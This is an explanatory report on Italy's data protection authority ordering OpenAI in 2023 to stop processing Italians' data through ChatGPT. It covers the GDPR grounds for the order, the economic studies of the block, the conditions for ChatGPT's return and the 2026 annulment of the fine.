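# Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT and the legal case that followed

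## November 2022 to March 2023: ChatGPT's launch and the grounds of Italy's order

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through its chatbot, ChatGPT. The Garante announced the order the next day, and OpenAI then shut off ChatGPT for users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April 2023, after making changes. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million.

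On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge held that by the time the Garante issued it, the case belonged to the Irish data protection authority. The judge did not examine OpenAI's other objections, and no court has yet ruled on whether the accusations of March 2023 were right. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary from June 2026, criticises the reasoning but also describes the result as an annulment with no finding on the merits. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment and lists no appeal.

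### What the GDPR requires, and of whom

The Garante is an independent body with a four-member board. In 2023 the members were Pasquale Stanzione (president), Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of information about identifiable people, in Italy. Every other EU country has an authority with the same job. The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, a very broad term that includes collecting data, storing it and training a model on it.

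Under the GDPR, all processing of personal data needs a legal basis. Article 6 lists six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public interest, and "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation process data without consent as long as people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The organisation must choose a basis before it starts. It must also tell people what it does with their data and why (Articles 12 to 14). The accuracy principle in Article 5 requires it to keep the data correct and take reasonable steps to fix or erase errors. Article 8 gives children extra protection through rules on their consent to online services. Article 25 requires organisations to build safeguards into a service from the design stage.

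Article 5 also puts the burden of proof on the organisation. Much of the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, depends on this rule, because OpenAI had to produce documents as evidence of the choices it said it had made.

OpenAI had no office in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Article 3(2) of the GDPR still covers a foreign company if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, free or paid, or monitors their behaviour there. OpenAI told the Garante that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview with an English-only interface, that it had not targeted Italy, and that the GDPR applied to it only once Europeans discovered the chatbot and began to use it as a service. The Garante answered that the test is what the company intends to offer, regardless of when the public finds it. It inferred OpenAI's intention from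 the product, which was online, free and easy to use, and from the fact that OpenAI and its outside lawyers began work on GDPR paperwork on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch. The dispute matters mainly for the training OpenAI did before the launch, because by 30 March 2023 OpenAI had been selling subscriptions for two months and, by its own account, was subject to the GDPR.

Which authority could act depended on whether the company had an establishment in the EU. Under the "one-stop-shop" in Article 56 of the GDPR, a company with an EU establishment answers mainly to one national authority for processing that affects people in several countries. This lead authority takes the decisions and consults the others. A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority, and Article 55 then leaves each national authority free to act on its own territory.

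OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. Until then, OpenAI dealt with each national authority separately, and the Garante could act without anyone else's agreement. Although the Tribunale di Roma annulled the fine, it accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened penalty proceedings in January 2024.

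### The leak of 20 March 2023

A software fault drew the Garante's attention to ChatGPT. On Monday 20 March, some users saw the titles of another person's conversations in their chat history, and some may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. A user reported the problem at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time, and OpenAI took the service offline.

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reports that the same fault also exposed payment details. Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time, it may have revealed information about 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active in that window. This included their name, email address, payment address, card type, the last four digits of their card number and its expiry date. The fault did not expose full card numbers. Another subscriber could see the information only by opening a confirmation email sent to the wrong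 person, or by going to the subscription management page at the wrong moment. OpenAI thought the number of people whose details someone else actually saw was "extremely low".

The cause lay in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to fetch user information from a fast temporary store. The servers shared a pool of connections to the store, each with one queue for requests and another for answers. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection, which might be for a different user, then received that answer. Usually the mismatch produced an error message, but occasionally the answer was the type of data the server expected, and the server displayed it. The fault caused little trouble until 1 a.m. on 20 March, when OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in cancelled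 requests. OpenAI mainly blamed the library, while the Garante later blamed the configuration of OpenAI's own systems, and both explanations fit the events.

The leak affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI emailed everyone it thought the fault might have affected and notified the Irish authority within the 72-hour legal limit. It did not notify the Garante, and this later became one of the grounds for the fine.

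The data leak was relatively small. The Garante dates the start of its investigation to press reports about it, and *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), the Italian news agency AGI's report of the announcement, also mentions the leak. But the order, issued ten days after the leak, does not mention it, and its grounds concern ChatGPT's normal operation.

### The four grounds of order no. 112

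The Garante's order, *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), is brief. It refers to media reports and a check by the Garante, then makes four complaints of a sentence or two each, without examples. It lists five GDPR articles (5, 6, 8, 13 and 25) but doesn't match them to the complaints.

The details are in the 2024 decision, in which the Garante assessed ChatGPT as it stood on 30 March 2023. The Garante was also the accuser, so its account calls for some caution, though it sets out OpenAI's replies at length.

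#### No information to users or non-users

The order's complaint under Article 13 was that OpenAI gave no information to ChatGPT's users or to the other people whose data it had collected. This was too sweeping about users, because OpenAI had a privacy policy, last updated on 14 March, and since the launch a pop-up had warned users that its trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems. But the policy was poor. It was available only in English, and the sign-up process did not link to it before people entered their details. It also listed purposes such as to "provide, administer, maintain, improve and/or analyze the Services" without explaining that OpenAI trained models on what users typed.

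The policy contained no information for non-users, people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data might be in its training text. OpenAI replied that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and articles since 2016, including documents on its earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3 that described the use of public internet text. This is a weak answer, because someone who has never heard of OpenAI is unlikely to read a technical paper on GPT-2 to learn whether their name is in the training data. The order was also loosely drafted on this point. It cites Article 13, which governs data that an organisation collects directly from the person, but not Article 14, which governs data obtained from elsewhere.

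#### No legal basis for training

The most far-reaching complaint was that OpenAI had no suitable legal basis under Article 6 for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the main stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free collection of web text. It also said it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed it to learn how language works and to answer questions.

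On 30 March OpenAI had a legal basis in mind. It had named legitimate interest in a draft internal assessment dated 24 February 2023. In its privacy policy of 14 March, it said that it relied on its legitimate interests when developing its services, but not what those interests were or that "developing" included training on data about people who did not use them. In a letter of 6 April, OpenAI referred to both legitimate interest and contract in a way the Garante found confused.

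In its March 2023 order, the Garante said that OpenAI had no appropriate legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. In its 2024 decision, it said only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Garante left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest can justify such training at all. It therefore never turned its broader accusation into a finding, which would have troubled every company that trains models on web text.

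#### False statements about people

ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and the order treated this as inaccurate processing of their data, which points to the accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR. The Garante's English press release, which the German legal publisher Otto Schmidt republished in *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, cites "the tests carried out so far" as confirmation that ChatGPT gave false information. Neither the order nor the press release describes a test or an affected person.

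OpenAI did not deny the problem, but said in its defence that a pop-up had warned users since the launch that answers could be wrong. Such a warning helps the reader of a false statement more than the person the statement is about, whom the accuracy principle is meant to protect. The harder problem is that there is no database entry to correct, because, as OpenAI explained to the Garante, ChatGPT's model produces the words most likely to come next rather than looking people up. OpenAI could try to train the error away and, if that failed, stop the chatbot from giving out information about that person. It is unclear whether this amounts to the "reasonable steps" the law requires, and the order's one sentence on accuracy does not address this.

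#### No age check

OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for users under 18. On 30 March, nothing at sign-up enforced either rule. The privacy policy only gave an email address for reporting that a child under 13 had supplied personal data. The regulator said in its order that the lack of age checks exposed children to answers unsuited to their development. The relevant rules are Articles 8 and 25 of the GDPR.

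OpenAI replied that its filters against violent, hateful and sexual output applied to users of every age. It also argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, and that Article 8 in particular applies only where processing is based on consent, which OpenAI did not rely on. The Article 8 argument seems to have succeeded. The Garante charged a breach of that article in January 2024, but the list of final findings that the Tribunale di Roma reproduces includes only Articles 24 and 25 on age verification. Those articles impose general duties to take suitable measures, and a company that sets an age limit but does nothing to enforce it would have difficulty showing that it has met them.

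The Garante extended the order to the data of everyone in Italy because OpenAI had no age check to tell children from adults, and because of the other breaches.

### How the order took effect

Stanzione issued the order alone, under an internal Garante rule for cases too urgent to wait for a board meeting. The board must ratify such a measure at its next suitable meeting, within 30 days at most, or the measure is void from the moment the president adopted it. The board ratified this one on 8 April 2023, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Critics soon disputed whether the case had been that urgent.

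The order took effect when OpenAI received it. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to offer any justification. As a foreign company, it had 60 days to appeal to a court. Disobeying the order carried administrative fines and, under Italian law, up to two years in prison.

The measure was legally a "provisional limitation" of processing under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. The Italian jurist Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, objected to commentators who called it a block on the service. She was right about the wording, since the order required OpenAI to stop processing certain data and left the means to the company. OpenAI itself cut off users in Italy, as Liguori and Foco (2023) note in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2023)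 nonetheless wrote that the order in effect made ChatGPT inaccessible from Italy, and it is hard to see what else OpenAI could have done at once, because a chatbot cannot run an account or answer a question without processing the user's data. However, cutting off these users did not affect the Italian names already in the training text.

### Was it the first national ban?

Within days of the order, the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT* (2023) called Italy the first European country to block the chatbot, and Razzante's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno* (2023) called the Garante the first authority in the world to take such a decision.

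The Garante had done much the same thing eight weeks earlier. On 2 February 2023 it issued an urgent order against Luka, the American company behind Replika, a chatbot that plays the part of a "virtual friend" or romantic partner. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites the same GDPR article and emergency rule as the ChatGPT order, carries only the president's name, and covers all users in Italy. Some of its sentences reappear almost word for word in the later one. The press used the same verb too, as in Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023). When the Garante later fined Luka €5 million, the EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board in which Europe's data protection authorities coordinate, described the system under Replika as generative AI, so the label cannot be defended by calling Replika an older kind of program.

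The two orders gave different reasons. The Replika order concerned children and emotionally fragile adults. Journalists' tests had found unsuitable replies to minors, users had complained of sexual content, and the chatbot carried on even when a user said they were under age. Only the ChatGPT order dealt with training data, false statements, and people who had never used the chatbot.

Italy lost access to ChatGPT because its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian residents' data, which no other authority had done before. It was the first country in Europe to lose the chatbot, which was already unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, where OpenAI did not offer it.

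## April 2023: whether the block was proportionate and what it cost

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister and leader of the right-wing League party, criticised the order on Sunday 2 April, two days after OpenAI cut off users in Italy. According to Dubai Eye's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*, Salvini wrote on Instagram that it was disproportionate and hypocritical, since "privacy issues concern practically all online services". He thought it could harm Italian business and innovation. Salvini, who had no power to overrule the Garante, wanted regulators and legislators to deal with the technology through international cooperation instead of blocking it.

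Critics in the technology industry agreed with him. ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts* reported their view that the ban hindered innovation and distracted from legitimate concerns about AI and privacy. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports that Jeremy Bertomeu, a business professor who studied the block's effect on share prices, complained that the Garante had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". That complaint would suit a new regulation better than an order under an existing one. The EU's legislators had already passed the GDPR, and the authorities that enforce it are independent so that they can act without consulting politicians first.

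### The objections and the replies

Salvini accused the Garante of hypocrisy for singling out ChatGPT. Wanted in Rome, an English-language news site, quotes him as saying there were "dozens" of other AI services. But besides the Replika order, the Garante had already restricted TikTok and fined Clearview AI, which makes facial recognition software. Later in 2023, ThePrint reported that Garante board member Agostino Ghiglia had announced a wide review of generative AI applications, with new investigations if necessary. These actions are a reasonable answer to Salvini's charge, but they do not explain why a problem common to much of the industry called for an immediate block.

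The Garante could also have used milder measures. Article 58(2) of the GDPR allows an authority to warn a company, reprimand it, or order it to comply by a set date. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* (2023), law professors Pollicino and De Gregorio questioned whether the block was proportionate and effective.

Some defenders replied that the order was already mild. Azzollini, for example, distinguished between limiting data processing and blocking a service. Mezza (2023), in *La solitudine del Garante*, went further and argued that the Garante had no coercive powers and had only given OpenAI 20 days to state its intentions. That is a misreading, since the order took effect at once and the 20 days were only for reporting back. Casilli (2023), in *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*, points out that ChatGPT stayed available in Italy until the evening of 31 March, when OpenAI's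 chief executive, Sam Altman, announced its withdrawal. OpenAI therefore had at least some control over when the service was withdrawn.

The Garante's next step slightly strengthens the critics' case. In April it gave OpenAI a list of changes to make by the end of the month and promised to suspend the block once OpenAI had made them. It could have sent a similar list on 30 March and left ChatGPT running, though nobody knows whether OpenAI would then have moved as quickly. The Garante had used a block as leverage before. In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, the lawyer Scudiero (2023) recalls that it imposed a similar measure on TikTok in early 2021 and lifted it only after TikTok promised stronger age checks.

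Salvini also feared that Italian companies and start-ups would fall behind the rest of Europe. Razzante, who called the order courageous and timely, replied that innovation must go together with fundamental rights. He conceded that an authoritarian ban on AI tools would make them less useful, and gave preventive medicine as an example of what people could lose. He did not estimate the losses from this block or the protection it would bring.

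Another objection was that people could easily get around the block. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses, but users could hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. Razzante's defence does not address this. It is a fair criticism of the block as a way to protect people, because anyone who used a VPN went on giving OpenAI their data. But it also weakens the argument about economic harm, since a block that is easy to avoid should do less harm.

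### Was it urgent?

The Garante's president had issued the order alone, citing urgency. A lawyer objected on the mailing list of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre in Turin, that the order did not explain what was so urgent. ChatGPT had been online for four months by then.

Antonio (2023), another contributor to the list, thought the reason was probably the leak of 20 March, which the Garante's press release mentioned but the order did not. OpenAI had fixed the fault by the time of the order. Borghi (2023), a co-director of the centre, pointed instead to ChatGPT's normal operation. Anyone who used the chatbot could see that it gave false information about people. Borghi argued that this was unlawful in itself and ruled out legitimate interest as a legal basis, and that such a serious breach could justify an urgent order. This explains why the Garante might want to act,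 but not why it could not wait for its board, which ratified the order only nine days later.

The Garante partly explained the urgency when it announced its conditions for ChatGPT's return. In Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), it said that the reasons for urgency would end once OpenAI met those conditions, which covered matters such as information for users and non-users, their rights, and the legal basis for training. The Garante therefore seems to have based the urgency on continuing breaches rather than on the leak. That position is coherent, but it would make almost any continuing breach urgent.

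### Other European regulators

The GDPR's one-stop-shop did not yet apply to OpenAI, so any national data protection authority could have acted alone, as Italy's had. Scudiero hoped the authorities would agree on a common response instead, and Pollicino and De Gregorio criticised the lack of European coordination.

The Irish and French authorities contacted the Garante to learn more about its decision, and the Irish one promised to coordinate with its counterparts across the EU, according to CS Hub, a cybersecurity news site. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists investigations announced in France on 11 April, Spain on 13 April and Germany on 24 April. The EDPB set up a task force for the authorities to exchange information on possible enforcement, according to Social Europe. None of the other authorities blocked ChatGPT.

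### What happened to programmers' output

The block gave economists a natural experiment because Italy suddenly lost ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to its economy, while its neighbours kept it. Three studies used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every change to a public project, so researchers can follow individual programmers from day to day.

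All three used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in Italy's output after the block and subtracts the change over the same dates in countries that kept ChatGPT. If output fell by 5% in Italy and by 2% in France, the method attributes the remaining three percentage points to the block. This works only if output in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the block.

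Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) on 20 April, while the block was still in force. They compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a "release", a version of a program ready for others to download. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points on Monday 3 and Tuesday 4 April, about half the previous average of 2.4%. The drop did not last beyond those two days.

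The drop was small in absolute terms. The sample had about 960 Italian users with a listed organisation, so over two days a fall of 1.2 points means roughly 23 fewer occasions on which one of them published a release. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested releases and three other measures, for users with and without a listed organisation. Of these eight comparisons, only the one for releases by users with a listed organisation showed a statistically significant fall. If the block had no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

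A year later the same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. The main measures were now whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and how many of the user's proposed changes other programmers accepted. Across all users, the study found no significant effect on either.

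Experienced users, whose accounts dated from before 2017, showed no systematic change in overall output. They did slightly worse on routine tasks. Their chance of closing an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2%. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their code.

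Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners code with errors they could not spot. They cite a test with 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. Each week they added up each user's new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. This total fell by 8.7% in Italy in the first week of the block, and by 6.4% over the whole four weeks. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, but did not change significantly among the more experienced groups.

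The 6.4% figure depends partly on the choice of baseline. Italian output had been drifting down relative to the other two countries since early February, although the difference was not statistically significant in any single week. A simple average of the study's weekly estimates gives 6.4% when the baseline is all eight weeks before the block, but about 4% when it is only the last four.

### Why the GitHub studies disagree

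Bonabi and colleagues think that Kreitmeir and Raschky's second study covered too short a period, because programmers design, write and test software over weeks. But the short period cannot be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues' own figure of 8.7% comes from the first week of the block, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change.

The studies also use different measures. A drop from five changes a day to three counts as lost output for Bonabi and colleagues, but not under Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure, which is whether a programmer worked that day at all. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead.

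The two teams also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky count anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, which covers about half of their sample and includes people with six years on the site. Bonabi and colleagues use a narrower group, the newest quarter of their sample. The studies also use different comparison countries, and only Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users to similar users abroad. These differences could explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain why one study found a gain for beginners and the other a loss of 15%. Until someone runs both methods on the same users, the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

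### What VPN use does to the estimates

Many people in Italy looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimate that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, on Monday 3 April, the first working day without ChatGPT. The increase faded over the next three days. They also found about 9% more users of Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location. These figures cover all internet users in Italy, so they do not measure how many programmers kept using ChatGPT.

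A programmer who kept using it through a VPN still counts as blocked in the GitHub studies. This makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. If a share *c* of users evades the block and loses nothing, then:

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × effect on those who really lost access

For example, if a quarter of users had evaded the block, a measured fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 8.5% among the rest. Both teams therefore argue that their estimates are, if anything, too low.

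That is less clear for the first few days, when people also spent time setting up VPNs. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought in 2023 that this was the likely cause of the two-day drop in releases. The lost time counts as harm from the block, but it doesn't show how useful ChatGPT was. Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the VPN problem by looking only at the first week, when they expected few people to have a VPN, but the search data suggest this was the wrong week to choose.

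As Kreitmeir and Raschky note in their 2024 paper, many organisations forbid VPNs on their networks, so employees may have lost more access to ChatGPT than people working on their own computers. Everyone could still use GitHub Copilot, a separate AI tool for writing code.

### The effect on share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues used share prices to look for economic harm. They matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU and the UK. They treated information and professional services companies as the most exposed to ChatGPT, because it could help with more of their employees' tasks. During the block, exposed Italian companies' shares did about 9% worse than expected from this comparison. Small and young companies also did worse, by about 7%.

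The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. One explanation the researchers offer is that the block protected large companies from smaller rivals that would have used ChatGPT to compete with them. So the study does not support the headline claim in Savat's article, published by Bertomeu's university, that the ban hurt Italy's "economy".

A 9% loss is also very large for four weeks without a chatbot, which could hardly have reduced a company's future profit by that much. The researchers suggest that investors may have feared stricter rules on AI in Italy. They point out that the exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But a cause unrelated to the block could also explain the lack of a recovery. To test whether general bad news about Italy was the cause, the researchers looked at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered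 its outlook for Italian government debt, and found no similar fall among the exposed companies.

The evidence about financial analysts is more convincing. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. The analysts in Italy used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts. Because both groups covered the same companies, news about those companies cannot easily explain the difference.

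### Why four weeks say little about the long run

None of these studies covered a long enough period to test Salvini's warning that Italy would fall behind. In April 2023 ChatGPT was four months old, and probably few companies had reorganised their work around it. Bertomeu and colleagues note that people widely expected it to return, so companies could postpone work instead of moving staff abroad or abandoning products. A permanent block would have forced such decisions, but it would also have given people more time to find substitutes, so multiplying the four-week loss would not give the cost of a longer block.

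Bonabi and colleagues' measure of learning comes closest to evidence on lasting harm. During the block, programmers in Italy took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages than expected from the comparison, a result of borderline statistical significance. The difference disappeared once ChatGPT was back.

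## April 2023 to December 2024: the conditions for ChatGPT's return and the European guidance that followed

OpenAI and the Garante settled the terms of ChatGPT's return within two weeks of the block. On 3 April 2023 OpenAI emailed the Garante to say it was willing to meet, and on 5 April its executives spoke to the Garante's board by video call. In letters of 6 and 7 April, OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the order.

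On 11 April 2023 the Garante kept the block in place but issued order no. 114, which set nine conditions. It promised to suspend the block as soon as OpenAI met conditions 1 to 7, which were due by 30 April. Conditions 8 and 9, on age verification and an information campaign, had later deadlines, so ChatGPT could return before OpenAI met them. The Garante continued investigating past breaches and kept the right to step in again if OpenAI's changes were inadequate.

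The Garante recorded OpenAI's responses in its 2024 decision:

| No. | What the Garante required | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains models on their data and what rights they have | 30 April | Published a notice on training in its privacy policy and help pages |
| 2 | Give users and non-users a tool to object to the use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Put a form for objections and erasure requests online for people in Europe |
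| 3 | Give users and non-users a tool to have false statements about them corrected or, if that is technically impossible, their data erased | 30 April | Took requests by email or through the same form, but was still researching how to make corrections |
| 4 | Show the notice to new users before they sign up and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Linked to the privacy policy on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and showed existing users a window with the links |
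| 5 | Stop citing contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6 | If it chose legitimate interest, let users object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7 | Add an age gate that keeps out anyone who gives an age under 18 | 30 April | Kept out under-13s, but admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed |
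| 8 | Submit a plan for age verification and start carrying it out | 31 May (plan), 30 September (start) | Sent a list of options on 31 May and chose the firm Yoti on 29 September |
| 9 | Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview on 15 May without agreeing the content |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met conditions 1 to 7, and ChatGPT was back in Italy the same day.

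### What the conditions left open

Non-users gained more from the conditions than users did. Users had been able to opt out of training since launch, at first by contacting OpenAI's support staff and from February 2023 through an online form. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024 that non-users had no such option until the Garante intervened. But non-users had to find out that the new form existed, and OpenAI had already trained the models behind ChatGPT by the time it was introduced. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain those models or to stop collecting text from the web.

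Condition 5 also left out the hardest legal question, the legal basis for training on text from the web. It covered only the data of ChatGPT's users, and no other condition addressed the question. Even for users it may have changed little, because OpenAI later told the Garante that it had relied on contract only to provide the chatbot, not to train its models.

The Garante announced that it would still be free to examine whichever legal basis OpenAI chose. In January 2024 it complained that OpenAI had not shown why it could do without consent. OpenAI replied that condition 5 had not required it to. This is correct on the wording, which let OpenAI choose freely between consent and legitimate interest. But the condition also referred to the principle of accountability, under which a company must be able to justify its choice.

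The age gate fell short of condition 7. The Garante had asked for a gate that excluded all minors, and explained in its press release that new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI asked new users for a date of birth and let 13- to 17-year-olds in if they confirmed that a parent had consented. Existing users had to state that they were over 13 and, if under 18, that they had a parent's consent.

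OpenAI's version matched the rule that condition 8 set for after age verification was in place, which would let teenagers use ChatGPT with a parent's express consent. A stricter rule made sense until then, because a teenager can falsely tick a box about parental consent as easily as one about age. The Garante seems not to have objected to the difference, since it cited only the information campaign when it accused OpenAI in January 2024 of disobeying order no. 114.

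### Correcting a false statement about a person

OpenAI had the least to offer on condition 3. If ChatGPT falsely says that Anna Bianchi, a fictional accountant in Bologna, has a fraud conviction, she can write to the email address OpenAI provides for correction requests. OpenAI told the Garante that it first tries fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the right answer) and, if that fails, adds a filter that keeps the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

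Fine-tuning makes the false statement less likely but does not rule it out. ChatGPT might now answer correctly when someone asks whether Anna Bianchi has a criminal record, but still name her when someone asks for accountants in Bologna with fraud convictions. OpenAI can only test for this by asking many different questions. If the error came from the training text, a later model trained on the same text could make it again.

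A filter is more dependable, but it doesn't correct anything. It stops ChatGPT from calling Bianchi a fraudster, but also from telling potential clients that she is an accountant. The model stays the same, so it may still contain the false association. A filter that matches names could also block information about another Anna Bianchi, or miss a misspelling. Neither remedy reaches people who have already read the false statement.

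Condition 3 allowed erasure where correction was technically impossible, but OpenAI's erasure is also limited. The company told the Garante that it keeps the data out of ChatGPT's answers and the training of future models, which leaves the current model unchanged. It argued that personal data should count as "dematerialised" after tokenisation, which turns text into numerical units for training.

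The Garante also asked how OpenAI handles news stories that someone has asked to have corrected. OpenAI answered that it tells users the date when each model's data ends. If a newspaper corrects a story after that date, ChatGPT may still repeat the original version.

OpenAI had also trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people who are not public figures, which should make cases like Bianchi's rarer. The Garante left it to the Irish authority to decide whether all these measures are enough. Chiara (2025) explains in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* that the Garante regarded the accuracy problem as a continuing breach that had not ended when the Irish authority took charge in February 2024.

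### Age checks from autumn 2023

OpenAI's plan of 31 May 2023 listed possible methods of age verification, including checks by an outside company, Italy's public digital identity system (SPID) and questions to confirm a parent's consent. OpenAI pointed out that European authorities had no common position on the issue. The Garante replied on 22 June that OpenAI had to choose a method itself by September.

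On 29 September, a day before the deadline for starting, OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen Yoti, a company that specialises in age checks. After a short trial it changed some of the details, and by 20 November it was offering users in Italy these methods:

- **Selfie:** Yoti estimates the user's age from a photo, then deletes the photo immediately.
- **Identity document:** Yoti scans a passport, driving licence or identity card and calculates the age from the date of birth. It deletes the data at the end of the session, or after 25 hours if the user does not finish.
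- **Credit card:** Yoti requests authorisation for a temporary payment of £0.30 on a card in the user's name.

In each case Yoti sends OpenAI only a session number and the result, so OpenAI does not see the photo or the document. This matters because the Garante had intervened to protect people's data, and age verification requires users to hand over more of it.

The checks were a clear improvement on a screen that accepts any date of birth. But OpenAI gave the error of the selfie estimate as 1.79 years, so a 12-year-old could pass for 13, the minimum age. The checks also do not show whether a 15-year-old's parents have agreed, although condition 8 required OpenAI to keep out minors who lacked a parent's express consent.

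### The information campaign of May 2023

Condition 9 required OpenAI to run a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to reach people who had no reason to visit its website. The campaign had to tell them that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could ask the company to erase it.

On 15 May, the day of the deadline, the business supplement of the newspaper La Repubblica printed an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Its topics included what people could do if they did not want OpenAI to train on their data. OpenAI also bought space in that day's print editions of La Repubblica and La Stampa for educational material about ChatGPT. It added a page to its website and proposed making a video with the Garante.

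Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition", because OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it beforehand. It asked for a new plan by the next day. OpenAI got more time and on 23 May offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. On 22 June the Garante replied that it could not judge the likely effect of the social media plans from the information it had, and that the press and television plans fell short of its expectations. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

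OpenAI later called the affair a misunderstanding. It told the Garante that it had no marketing department at the time and that order no. 114 already contained the main points of the message. But the order plainly required agreement on the content, and OpenAI did not seek it. The Garante's objection was also substantive, because two newspapers on one day would reach only a small part of a public that included almost anyone whose name was on the web. However, its one-day deadline for a new plan was hardly realistic. ChatGPT had been back for more than two weeks by then, so the Garante could no longer make its return conditional on a better campaign. It penalised the failure in the 2024 fine instead.

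### The European taskforce

On 13 April 2023, two days after order no. 114, the EDPB created a taskforce on ChatGPT because each national authority could still reach its own conclusions about OpenAI. The company, which had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, also had to answer many authorities at once. The taskforce drew up a common list of questions, which several authorities sent to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

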